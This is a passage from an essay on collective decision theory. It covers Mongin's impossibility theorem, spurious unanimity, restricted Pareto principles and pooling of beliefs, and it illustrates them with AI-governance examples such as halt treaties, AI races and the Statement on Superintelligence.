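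Member 1 has weight a on the council and member 2 has weight 1 − a. The council, like its members, assigns 1 to flourishing and 0 to extinction. Three acts are enough to show the problem.

1. The present for certain is worth 0.9 to member 1 and 0.3 to member 2. The council must therefore value the present at 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a.
2. An act that leads to flourishing if monitoring works, and to extinction otherwise, is worth 0.7 to member 1 and 0.1 to member 2. These are simply their probabilities that monitoring works, so the council's probability must be 0.1 + 0.6a.
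3. An act that preserves the present if monitoring works, and leads to extinction otherwise, is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to member 1 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to member 2. The council must value it at 0.03 + 0.6a.

A council that maximises expected utility must also value the third act at its probability that monitoring works times its utility for the present. This gives

(0.1 + 0.6a)(0.3 + 0.6a) = 0.03 + 0.6a

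which simplifies to a² = a. The only solutions are a = 0 and a = 1, so one member must have all the weight. With equal weights, the left side is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.33. The gap between the two sides is a(1 − a)(p₁ − p₂)(s₁ − s₂), the same expression that measured how much linear pooling disturbed the independence of two safeguards. In both cases the average of two products differs from the product of the averages.

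Mongin's general proof makes the same comparison for every outcome and every state. For two members it leads to

a₁u₁(p₀ − p₁) + a₂u₂(p₀ − p₂) = 0

where the group's probability for a state is p₀, the members' probabilities for it are p₁ and p₂, and their utilities for an outcome are u₁ and u₂. Unless one member's utilities are just a rescaled copy of the other's, the equation can hold for every outcome only if both terms are zero. Any member who has some weight must therefore have the same probabilities as the group. Two members with different probabilities can't both have weight.

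### Weak and strong Pareto

The weak Pareto principle applies only when every member strictly prefers the same act, so a council can satisfy it by copying one member. The strong principle rules this out. Suppose the council copies member 1, who is indifferent between the present and a lottery with a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction. Member 2 values the lottery at 0.9 and the present at only 0.3. No member prefers the present and member 2 strictly prefers the lottery, so the strong principle requires the council to prefer the lottery too, but a council that copies member 1 is indifferent.

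The council could satisfy the strong principle by following member 1 and using member 2's preferences to break ties. But this rule does not maximise expected utility, because a tiny change in the odds could make member 2's view irrelevant, however strong it was. Under strong Pareto, two members who differ in both beliefs and values therefore cannot form a group that maximises expected utility.

For larger groups, Mongin considers diversity in probabilities and in utilities separately. If no member's probabilities are a mixture of the others', weak Pareto requires the group to take its utilities from one member. If the utilities are diverse in a similar sense, the group must take its probabilities from one member. If both conditions hold, it must take both from the same member. Under the stricter strong Pareto principle, a solution can exist with diverse probabilities only if everyone's utilities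 are the same apart from scale and direction, and with diverse utilities only if everyone's probabilities are the same.

Some larger groups don't meet these diversity conditions and can avoid the impossibility. Suppose two more people join the council, one who shares member 1's belief about monitoring and member 2's view of the present, and one who shares member 2's belief and member 1's view. The average probability is still 0.4 and the average utility of the present is still 0.6. The four members value the third act in the proof at 0.63, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.09. These values average to 0.24, which now equals 0.4 × 0.6. The enlarged council can therefore average beliefs and values separately without violating the Pareto principle.

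The two sides of the equation are equal for the larger council because its members' beliefs and values are unrelated. Someone who expects monitoring to work is no more likely than anyone else to value the present highly. Groups deciding about AI can't assume this. In Field's survey, the experts who thought AI controllable also tended to want it sooner, and a correlation of that kind makes the two sides differ.

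Another limitation is that the theorem covers every act one could describe, including the artificial ones in the proof. A council that only has to compare one treaty with one licensing scheme can choose weights that give the unanimous answer. But it would have to choose them after seeing the members' opinions about those two acts, and the same weights could fail if someone proposed a leakier treaty.

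### State-dependent utility

The proof assumes that the present is equally good whether or not monitoring works. More generally, the theorem assumes state-independent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state is true. This is not always realistic. In the standard counterexample, the states are "I live" and "I die", and most people value money differently in the two. Mongin investigated whether dropping the assumption would remove the conflict.

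In a sense it does, because the council can add up its members' expected utilities for each act and let the utilities of outcomes vary between states as much as the sums require. This respects every unanimous preference. With equal weights and a probability of 0.4 that monitoring works, the council's choices fit a utility of 0.825 for the present if monitoring works and 0.45 if it fails. Preserving the present is then better than building if monitoring works and worse if it fails. So the treaty has the better result in both states, and the council prefers it by 0.66 to 0.49.

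Neither member thinks that monitoring makes the present better or worse. The council's utility changes only because its members' influence changes. Member 1's probability that monitoring would work was seven times member 2's, so if it works, member 1's values get seven eighths of the weight and the council's utility is 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.3 = 0.825. Raiffa's formula shifts the weights of a linear pool in the same way when evidence arrives. It is reasonable to give more weight to the beliefs of someone who predicted well, but it is hard to see why predicting that monitoring would work should give someone more say over how the council values the present.

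The council also no longer has a definite probability. Its choices fit a 0.4 probability that monitoring works, but fit 0.5 equally well if it rescales its utilities in each state to compensate. It couldn't tell a court or regulator how likely it thought an accident was. Mongin therefore regards this solution as mathematically trivial and thinks it gives up too much of what made expected utility attractive.

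He then tried an intermediate theory by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, which allows state-dependent utilities but still determines probabilities by using the preferences a person would have if she held a specified set of probabilities. Mongin admits that people may find it meaningless to say what they would prefer with beliefs that aren't their own. The conflict returns under this theory, but only for some states. If a two-person group respects unanimity in both the actual and the hypothetical preferences, its probability for each state must match one member's, unless the members' utilities in that state are essentially the same.

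Mongin concludes that the original paradox doesn't fully return with state-dependent utility, but that state-dependent utility can't be called a solution either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, also found that two people can reach a compromise of this kind only under very restrictive conditions. State dependence is worth including where members value an outcome differently in different states. In the halt-treaty example they don't, so including it would only make the group's choices look consistent.

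### Weaker standards of rationality

Another possibility is that expected utility demands too much. Zuber tested this with a much broader class of preferences. The members and the group must still rank all acts consistently and without sudden jumps. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, they must rank it at least as high overall. They must also follow expected utility for lotteries with known odds, but they don't need a single probability for anything else. The class includes the preferences of cautious people who consider a range of probabilities and judge each act by its worst expected utility within that range.

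This extra freedom barely helps, because Zuber proves that a group in this class can satisfy strong Pareto only if all its members maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. In one respect this is worse than Mongin's result, since even cautious members who agree completely about the range of probabilities can't form such a group. The theorem assumes that for each member there are two lotteries between which only she has a preference. Members 1 and 2 meet this condition, because only member 2 has a preference between the present and a 90% chance of flourishing, and only member 1 has one between the present and a 30% chance.

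The reason is easiest to see in a table with a row for each member and a column for each state, where each cell contains that member's utility in that state. The Pareto principle lets the group evaluate an act by summarising each row and then combining the summaries, and the demand about states lets it do the same with columns. If both methods must rank acts the same way, the group can do little except add up the cells with fixed weights, which brings back expected utility. Zuber credits this insight to earlier work by Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Mongin.

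*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an additional unanimity condition, which lets the group rank one act at least as high as another only if some member does. A group that satisfies both this condition and the usual Pareto principle can respect all its members' preferences only if they share a single set of probabilities. Allowing a range of probabilities while keeping all the demands achieves very little, though groups can still drop one of them, as later sections explain.

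### Why a different pooling rule doesn't help

The council could replace linear pooling with another rule for combining its members' beliefs about monitoring. Geometric pooling gives a 34% chance that monitoring works, and with the present at 0.6 the council still prefers licensing, by 0.583 to 0.567. Multiplicative pooling with an even prior gives 21%, and the preference for licensing grows to 0.59 against 0.56. Dietrich finds that the rule also makes almost no difference in the duel between two gentlemen, where the pair's expected utility from the duel is −0.75 with linear pooling and −0.74 with geometric pooling.

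The leaky treaty example can be adapted to work against any compromise formula. The two thresholds that decide between the treaty and the licensing scheme were one half for p and 0.55 for s in the original example, but they move if we change how often either scheme leaks and how good the gamble on building is. Suppose the council's probability and its utility for the present both lie strictly between its members' figures. We can then set the threshold for p just above the council's probability and the threshold for s just below its utility. Member 1 is above both thresholds and member 2 is below both, so they both prefer the treaty. The council is below the threshold for p but above the threshold for s, so it prefers licensing.

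The theorems about pooling probabilities were easier to avoid, since a group could give up one demand on the formula or consider only two states. The halt-treaty example has only two states, and geometric pooling still leads the council to reject the treaty that both members prefer.

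## Spurious unanimity

A council that rejects a treaty all its members prefer has made a mistake only if it ought to respect that shared preference. Mongin argues that it need not do so when the members prefer the treaty for conflicting reasons, and he calls such agreement spurious unanimity. He wrote the paper that makes this argument for a conference in 1997, and it influenced other work on the Pareto principle before a journal published it almost unchanged in 2016.

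### An argument from reasons

Mongin imagines an observer, such as a policymaker, who has to rank two options for a society. She knows what everyone prefers and why. He makes three claims about her:

1. She should have reasons for ranking one option above the other.
2. People's preferences between the options are not in themselves reasons for her to do so.
3. She may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, and may not add values or forecasts of her own.

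Together, these claims imply that the observer can get her reasons only from other people's reasons. If everyone prefers an option for the same reasons, she can adopt those reasons. If they prefer it for conflicting reasons, she can't adopt them all and has no permitted way of choosing between them, so she doesn't have to share their preference.

The argument leaves her without a ranking of the options, so it doesn't follow that she should choose the other one. An adviser to the council could not recommend the halt treaty just because both members prefer it, but she would also need a separate argument to recommend licensing, for instance that averaging probabilities and utilities is the right way to decide.

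Defenders of the Pareto principle are most likely to dispute the second claim. Mongin supports it by noting that a preference may express only a taste. If someone would rather read than exercise, it doesn't follow that he ought to read or that the public should pay for more libraries, even if everyone shares his taste. A preference can also conflict with a person's welfare, as when a smoker prefers to continue although stopping would be better for him. Even rational, careful people with good reasons for their preferences can reach a spurious agreement, because the problem is how their reasons differ.

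The third claim expresses the individualist idea that a society's ranking should come from its members. Without it, the observer could decide whose reasons were better, but then her own judgement would settle the matter and the members' unanimity would add nothing.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming and a neighbour whose rapid modernisation has damaged its own environment and traditions. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country agree to it. Some of them dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to end it within a generation. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone wants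 the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about its effects. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not base its case for funding the bridge on this agreement.

The impossibility theorem doesn't show whether a group should give up expected utility or unanimity. According to Mongin, most writers give up unanimity because they think rationality requires expected utility. They have to explain why a group must meet the same standard of rationality as a person. His own argument against unanimity doesn't need that explanation, because it only requires the observer to have reasons.

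### Why spurious agreements are easy to find

Mongin gives a general recipe for two people. Suppose the first prefers outcome c to outcome d and the second prefers d to c. They also disagree about some event E, which the first thinks more likely than not and the second thinks less likely than not. Act a leads to c if E happens and to d if it doesn't, and act b does the reverse. For each person,

EU(a) − EU(b) = (2P(E) − 1)(U(c) − U(d))

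As in the halt-treaty example, both brackets are positive for one person and negative for the other, so both people prefer a. Each thinks a is more likely to produce the outcome the other wants to avoid.

Any difference between two people's probabilities is enough for the recipe if they can combine events. This matters because even the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below one half. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe has a 25% chance and the other a 0.1% chance, and both agree that an unrelated lottery machine has a 40% chance of drawing a red ball. Let E be the event of a catastrophe, a red ball or both. The first person's probability for E is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55%, and the second's is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.4, or about 40%, so they fall on opposite sides of one half. The same happens for any chance of a red ball between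 a third and just under a half, so there are infinitely many such events.

Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, which lets people divide events as finely as they like, spurious agreements exist whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. He suspects the same holds in other theories where people act on separate beliefs and desires, but he doesn't try to prove it.

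Real policies don't depend on lottery machines, so the recipe doesn't show how often spurious agreements occur in politics. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a more realistic case. Some voters want to approve an amendment and others want to reject it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the electorate shares its view. Both sides support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, because each expects to get its way. Similarly, people who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up might all support a new international agency if each side expected to control it.

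### Whether the argument proves too much

Mongin also applies his argument to choices without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" are glad to see the old way of life go but regret the convenience, because better-off poor people will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" are glad about the convenience but regret the loss of the old way of life. Both groups support the bridge because, for each, the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin thinks that this agreement doesn't bind the observer either, since she would have to decide which effects were good, and the groups disagree about that.

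If he is right, much of ordinary politics rests on agreements that bind nobody. Metschl recounts an example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a Catholic and a communist with quite different aims agree that a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) defends a related kind of agreement, in which people accept a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. He regards such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks to show each other respect.

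Many of these agreements are not spurious, because the reasons behind them differ without conflicting. A cyclist may want a street closed to cars for safety, and a café owner may want it closed to attract customers. Neither has to regard the other's reason as a drawback, so an observer can accept both. Mongin sometimes describes spurious unanimity as agreement for different reasons, but his argument requires the reasons to conflict.

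The cynics and sentimentalists have conflicting reasons, but the objection to their agreement is weaker than in the original bridge example. Suppose each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1, so that the bridge is worth 2 to both groups. If the observer averages their values for each effect, both effects are worth 1 and the bridge is again worth 2. Without uncertainty there are no probabilities to multiply by, so separate averaging can't reverse a unanimous preference. Both groups also know exactly what they will get, and neither will regret its choice.

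Under the halt treaty, by contrast, member 2 will end up worse off than under licensing if monitoring works, and member 1 will if it fails. Mongin takes seriously the principle that an observer should choose an option that increases everybody's welfare. If preferences reflect welfare, this principle supports the bridge when its effects are certain, but it doesn't support the treaty in either state. This is a good reason to limit his argument to agreements that depend on conflicting forecasts.

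### The case for respecting unanimity

Metschl points out that members of a group may insist on their unanimous choice even when they know that their beliefs and values differ radically. Neither member of the council would have a complaint if it signed the treaty. If it rejected the treaty, both would, and it is hard to say for whose sake the council would be overruling them.

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, defends people who bet against each other in financial markets. Two investors may trade only because their beliefs differ, and both may know this. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl want regulators to restrict such trades, because the trades make both investors' incomes less predictable and can't profit both. Duffie replies that the investors are consenting adults, and he sees no good reason to stop them if nobody else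 is harmed. In his view, a person's beliefs are as much her own as her tastes, so a rule that accepts trades based on different tastes but not on different beliefs needs a justification that nobody has supplied.

He adds that one can't tell from choices alone which kind of difference led to a trade. An investor who thinks a crash is likely may make the same choices as one who thinks it unlikely but would value money more if it happened. This is a serious difficulty for a regulator who sees only trades, but less serious for a council, whose members can be asked to explain their probabilities to each other.

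Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, argue that a regulator can't consistently ban any trade that all its participants want. They place three demands on the regulator:

- It allows any trade among people who share the same beliefs.
- If it allows several unrelated trades of this kind, it also allows them all to happen together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows either of them alone.

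Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a barrel of oil will cost more than $100 a year from now, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They want to bet a dollar on it. Cai shares Ann's belief and would be poor if the price were low, while Djal shares Bill's belief and would be poor if it were high. A regulator has to let Ann insure Cai and Bill insure Djal, since each pair agrees about the odds, and it has to let both trades happen together. Everyone then ends up with the same money as if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal had insured each other. If the regulator leaves out Cai and Djal, it has to allow the bet between Ann and Bill.

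A regulator could reasonably reject the last demand. Ann was trading with someone who shared her beliefs, but once Cai and Djal have gone, she is trading with someone who doesn't. The proof also depends on dividing one set of trades into separate bargains, which a council can't do with an AI treaty because the treaty applies to everyone at once. Duffie, too, defends only trades that harm nobody else, and an AI catastrophe would harm a great many people who had not agreed to any trade.

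Another defence of unanimity appeals to democracy. Mongin accepts that a government ought to do what all its citizens decide, but denies that this supports the Pareto principle, which concerns what they prefer. He thinks spurious agreements probably cause some difficulty for democratic sovereignty, but not enough to call it into question. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, makes a similar distinction and calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid". Democrats say that people's preferences should determine what happens. A different view is that what is good for each person determines what is good overall. The Pareto principle mixes the two by inferring what is good overall from what people prefer. Farber, in *Autonomy, Welfare, Pareto Principle*, also denies that the principle has any deep connection with individual freedom.

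Whether the council may sign the treaty is therefore a separate question from whether the treaty is the better policy. If the members have the authority to decide and both vote to sign, the council may sign, even though their agreement doesn't show that the treaty is better. An adviser whose job is to identify the better policy can't rely on that agreement, but her doubts don't entitle the chair to overrule the members.

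### Self-interest and shared responsibility

The weight unanimity deserves may also depend on who bears the consequences. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes two people considering an investment. It returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%. Both put the chance of success at 9%, so neither wants to invest. If they pool their probabilities for each event separately, they get 50% for each and a 25% chance of success, which favours investing.

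They disagree only about probabilities here, so this is not strictly spurious unanimity, but their reasons for refusing still conflict. Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting their refusal if they would be investing their own money. The pluralist defence is that rational people can disagree even when they know each other's opinions, so the disagreement doesn't show that either has made an error for others to correct. The liberal defence is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

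Now suppose the two are trustees investing money for a child. They have no right to make mistakes with her money, and their own preferences carry no weight of their own. Their probabilities are information for the group to use, and Nehring argues that the group can reasonably arrive at 25% and invest. Oddly, this implies that either of them would be right to refuse as the only trustee, but the two together would be right to invest. Nehring accepts this and suggests that a group with a shared responsibility has its own beliefs, which don't have to match those of any member.

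The trustee argument works only if 25% is the better estimate. That depends on how expertise is distributed, as it did with the two premises of an AI catastrophe. The argument shows that trustees may overrule their own unanimous view when they have a good reason, but they must find that reason themselves.

The directors of an AI company have a personal stake in preventing extinction, since they would die too, but they are also responsible for other people. Almost everyone else who would die has no seat on the board, and many of the people who would lose their chance to live have not been born. The directors are therefore much more like trustees than like people investing their own money. The liberal defence fails because they have no right to gamble with other people's lives. The pluralist defence is also weaker, because the directors owe the public the best available estimate, even if each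 director's own estimate is reasonable.

A board that votes unanimously not to build is also deciding for other people. Experts on the LEAP panel expect rapid AI progress to prevent many deaths from disease, so people could die because of a delay. A worldwide referendum would be closer to a case of self-interest, but its voters would still be deciding for children and later generations. Nehring leaves open how to treat cases in which people share a responsibility but also have legitimate interests of their own.

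### The Statement on Superintelligence

An agreement is spurious only if it depends on a disagreement about beliefs offsetting a disagreement about values. It would therefore end if people came to share either their beliefs or their values while still disagreeing about the other. Agreements about AI often include people with very different politics, but that alone doesn't make the agreements spurious.

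AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025 more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a ban on developing AI that can outsmart humans. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts the number of signatories at over 50,000. They included the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, asked who would have predicted those two names on the same letter.

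In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes some of the signatories' reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited developers' own view that the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would be a power we could neither understand nor control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising. The historian Yuval Noah Harari feared that superintelligence would break the operating system of civilisation.

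These people emphasise different harms, but their reasons mostly support one another. Fry is unlikely to see the risk of extinction as a reason to build superintelligence, and Russell is unlikely to welcome AI that grooms children. Several signatories also hope that more limited AI tools will cure diseases. Their agreement therefore looks like that of the cyclist and the café owner.

One possible exception concerns signatories who disagree about whether superintelligence would be desirable if it were safe. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he might welcome it once it was safe. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called its creation immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous. Suppose one signatory wants safe superintelligence and supports the ban because she expects researchers to meet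 its conditions within a few years. Another never wants superintelligence and supports the ban because he expects nobody ever to meet them. Their agreement would be spurious, because if each held the other's forecast, she might oppose the ban as a permanent loss and he might oppose it as a route to something he rejects.

Bengio's and Moore's values may differ in this way, judging by their remarks, but neither said how long he expected a ban to last. Both also regard the present path as dangerous, which would be reason enough for each to sign, whatever he thought about the distant future. On this evidence their agreement is genuine for now, although it may end if a scientific consensus forms that superintelligence is safe. The evidence does not cover Bannon and Rice, whose reasons Hardin does not quote.

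In a national poll that the institute released with the statement, only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. But people can reject the status quo without agreeing on what should replace it. In the same poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73% supported robust regulation. A government choosing a policy should therefore look at support for each option.

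### The wish to build first

Rival AI developers all seem to want to build the most powerful systems first. In 2015 Sam Altman, who soon afterwards co-founded OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Anthropic has explained its work similarly, saying that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

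This is not a unanimous preference, because each developer wants a different company to be first. They could instead agree that a race is better for everyone than a halt. But these statements assume that a halt is impossible, so they don't show that either company would prefer a race if a halt were available.

Suppose two developers both prefer a race to a halt. Each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, values its own victory at 8 and its rival's at −12, and values a halt at 0. The race is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2 to each. But their average utility is −2 whoever wins, so a group that averaged their values would choose a halt whatever odds it used. Their agreement to race is spurious for the same reason as the agreement to fight a duel.

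Vague beliefs can produce a similar result even when people share them. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other state these values are swapped. Both think the probability of each state is somewhere between 20% and 80%. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because at the most favourable probability the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to each of them. But Ann and Bob reach that figure at opposite ends of the range, and the reform's average utility is −20 in both states. Two developers who shared similarly vague beliefs about who would win the AI race could both refuse to endorse a halt for the same reason.

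Altman's and Anthropic's stated reasons suggest a different kind of disagreement, in which everyone wants AI to be safe but each developer trusts itself more than its rivals. Suppose two developers each think they have a 70% chance of winning the race, and that their own system would have a 90% chance of being safe and their rival's a 30% chance. Each then puts the chance of a safe outcome at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. If they average their answers to each question separately, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the system has a 60% chance of being safe whoever builds it. If both required at least a two-thirds chance of safety, both would choose to race, but the pooled answers would favour a halt. The developers have identical values, so this is the same problem the trustees had, and they would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone else.

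## Narrower unanimity principles that keep the group rational

Two developers may both prefer an AI race to a halt because each expects to win, but their agreement gives the group no good reason to race. Most unanimous preferences don't rest on conflicting expectations like these, and a group that ignored them all would lose its most persuasive guide. One solution is for the group to keep a single probability assignment and a single utility function but respect only some unanimous preferences, though economists disagree about which ones.

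### Agreement on the relevant probabilities

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) limit the Pareto principle to lotteries, which they define as acts whose outcomes depend only on events that all the members give the same probability. Under this principle, a group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The principle applies to a choice between building advanced AI and preserving the present, because the council members agree on the chance that building leads to flourishing. It doesn't apply to the halt treaty, because they disagree about whether monitoring would work.

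Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group satisfies this principle exactly when its utilities are a linear combination of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. Dietrich calls this linear-linear aggregation. The council that averaged beliefs and values therefore satisfied this principle, even though it rejected a treaty both members preferred.

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, but the result for probabilities is more surprising, because the principle covers only events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The proof starts with an event that every member thinks is 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must therefore assign the event a probability of 50%.

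Now suppose each member thinks two events, F and G, are equally likely. Member 1 might give both 70% and member 2 might give both 10%. In Savage's theory there is an event H whose probability, for every member and for the group, is the average of the probability that F happens and the probability that G doesn't. Each member puts H at 50%, so the group must as well, which is possible only if it gives F and G the same probability. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. This is eventwise independence for one fixed group, and it leads to linear pooling as before.

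The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on values. An AI company could give its engineers most of the weight on how likely an accident is and its directors most of the weight on how bad it would be. The theorem also allows negative weights, so a group would need further conditions to exclude them.

Gilboa and colleagues, like Mongin, claim only that a spurious agreement doesn't justify an act, not that the group should do the opposite. They also worry that a ruling party told that the impossibility theorems rule out combining everyone's preferences might feel excused from trying to represent minorities.

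### The duel before and after new information

Their main example is a duel between two gentlemen who are both confident of winning. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. Dietrich changes the story so that the gentlemen can learn something. The first gentleman would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where they are equally strong but he has a better weapon. The first gentleman still fears death, whereas the second is so reckless that he values dying at 0.

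Both then learn that the second gentleman has no superior weapon, which rules out state 3.

| | Utility if first wins, if second wins | Old probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 | Old value of duel | New probabilities of states 1, 2 | New value of duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1, −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0, 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
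| Linear-linear group | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Linear-geometric group | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.01 |

Both men want to fight throughout, and at first the group refuses under either rule. The news that there is no superior weapon should change the group's decision. The linear group thought state 1 five times as likely as state 2, and ruling out state 3 doesn't affect that ratio. By Bayes' rule, its new probabilities should be 83% and 17%, which makes the duel worth 0.08. But averaging the gentlemen's new opinions gives 72% and 28%, so the group still refuses. If it had planned to fight on learning this news, it would now abandon that plan.

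The linear-geometric group averages utilities but pools probabilities geometrically. Its new probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule requires, and it carries out the plan. Dietrich notes that the linear group can't fix its problem by letting the weights depend on the members' current opinions, unless one member gets all the weight on beliefs. Raiffa's shifting weights would work because they also depend on earlier opinions.

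Dietrich's theorem makes three demands on a group that maximises expected utility:

- When everyone learns the same thing, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
- If the members have the same probabilities for everything and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- Small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

If the members' values stay fixed, only linear-geometric rules meet all three. If values can change too, the weights may depend on the members' values but not on their beliefs.

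The theorem fails when there are exactly two states, because linear-linear rules then also meet the demands. With two states, anyone who learns something about which is true learns the whole answer, so no disagreement is left to pool. This exception is of little use to the council. Its two states are that monitoring works and that it fails, which can't describe partial evidence such as the result of a trial inspection. Adding that result makes four states, and the theorem applies.

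Geometric pooling can overrule people who agree on both the values and the only probability that matters to the decision. In the earlier example, two experts both put catastrophe at 21% but disagreed about its cause. Suppose they also agree that the benefits of building are worth 1, delay is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −5. Building is then worth 0.79 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.26 to each of them, so both would delay. The geometric pool puts catastrophe at 10%, which makes building worth about 0.39, so the group builds. The linear-linear rule would never overrule them, because it respects unanimous preferences among people who share either their beliefs or their values.

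Dietrich would reply that the agreement on 21% is suspect. He describes people who all believe that Brexit would harm the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and are truthful, and others because they think the advisers denied it and are mistaken. He calls a preference based on such a belief indirectly spurious, which is why his second demand applies only when members agree about everything. The reply is fair for the Brexit case, but it doesn't show that 21% is too high.

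Dietrich conjectures that any rule satisfying both restricted Pareto and Bayesian updating would have to take the group's beliefs from a single member.

### When agreement hides what people know

Agreement on probabilities can also mislead when the members have seen different evidence. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose a tenth are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. An observer who saw neither ball asks each person how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls (none or two).

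Someone who drew a black ball would say 90%, because the other person probably drew black as well. Someone who drew a white ball would say 10%. If both say 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is therefore even, so the correct probability is 100% despite their agreement on 10%.

The observer would go wrong even if she respected only preferences that rest on shared beliefs and values. If both people want the same prize, both would rather bet that the number is odd, and for the same reason, but they would be sure to lose.

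Any average of the two answers is 10%. Geometric pooling does better if the observer asks about each of the four possible pairs of draws. Each person knows the colour of one ball, and two whites is the only pair that neither has ruled out, so geometric pooling gives it 100%, while linear pooling still gives it 10%.

Mongin and the economist Marcus Pivato call a related problem complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an example whose figures also fit a story about an AI company. The company's system has failed because exactly one of three components is faulty. Everyone starts by giving A and B a 3/7 probability each of being the faulty component, and C a 1/7 probability. One engineer's tests rule out A, so she now gives B 75% and C 25%. Another engineer's tests rule out B, so he gives A 75% and C 25%.

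Both engineers would rather replace A and B than replace C, and they agree on the probabilities relevant to that choice, so restricted Pareto favours replacing A and B. Yet the two sets of tests together prove that the fault is in C. The geometric pool again gives the right answer, but only because each engineer is certain that the component they tested is not at fault. If each had instead left a 1% chance that it was, the probability that the fault is in C would be 93% given their combined evidence, but 59% under the geometric pool and 25% under the linear pool.

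These problems disappear if people can talk. In the urn case, each person hears the other say 10%, works out that the other ball was white, and moves to 100%. Mongin suspects that harder cases need more rounds of discussion, and that no fixed number of rounds is always enough. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, adds that people must also have a common interest in sharing what they know. Engineers in one company usually have that interest, but rival companies and governments often don't. A council of their delegates should therefore be more suspicious of an agreed probability than the participants in the adversarial collaboration should be, because those participants had spent weeks sharing their evidence.

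### Almost-objective uncertainty

Pivato and Tchouante have a broader objection to restricted Pareto. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both the evidential problem of choosing the group's probabilities and the ethical problem of choosing its utilities. Their own principle fixes the form of the group's utility function but is weak enough to leave its probabilities open.

They rely on events to which people with very different beliefs must assign nearly the same probability. Take the share of the world's electricity that data centres will use in 2040, written as a decimal. Suppose one member thinks high shares more likely, with a probability density of 2x at share x, and another thinks low shares more likely, with a density of 2(1 − x). Their probabilities that a given digit is a 7 are as follows.

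| Digit after the decimal point | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 5% |
| Second | 10.5% | 9.5% |
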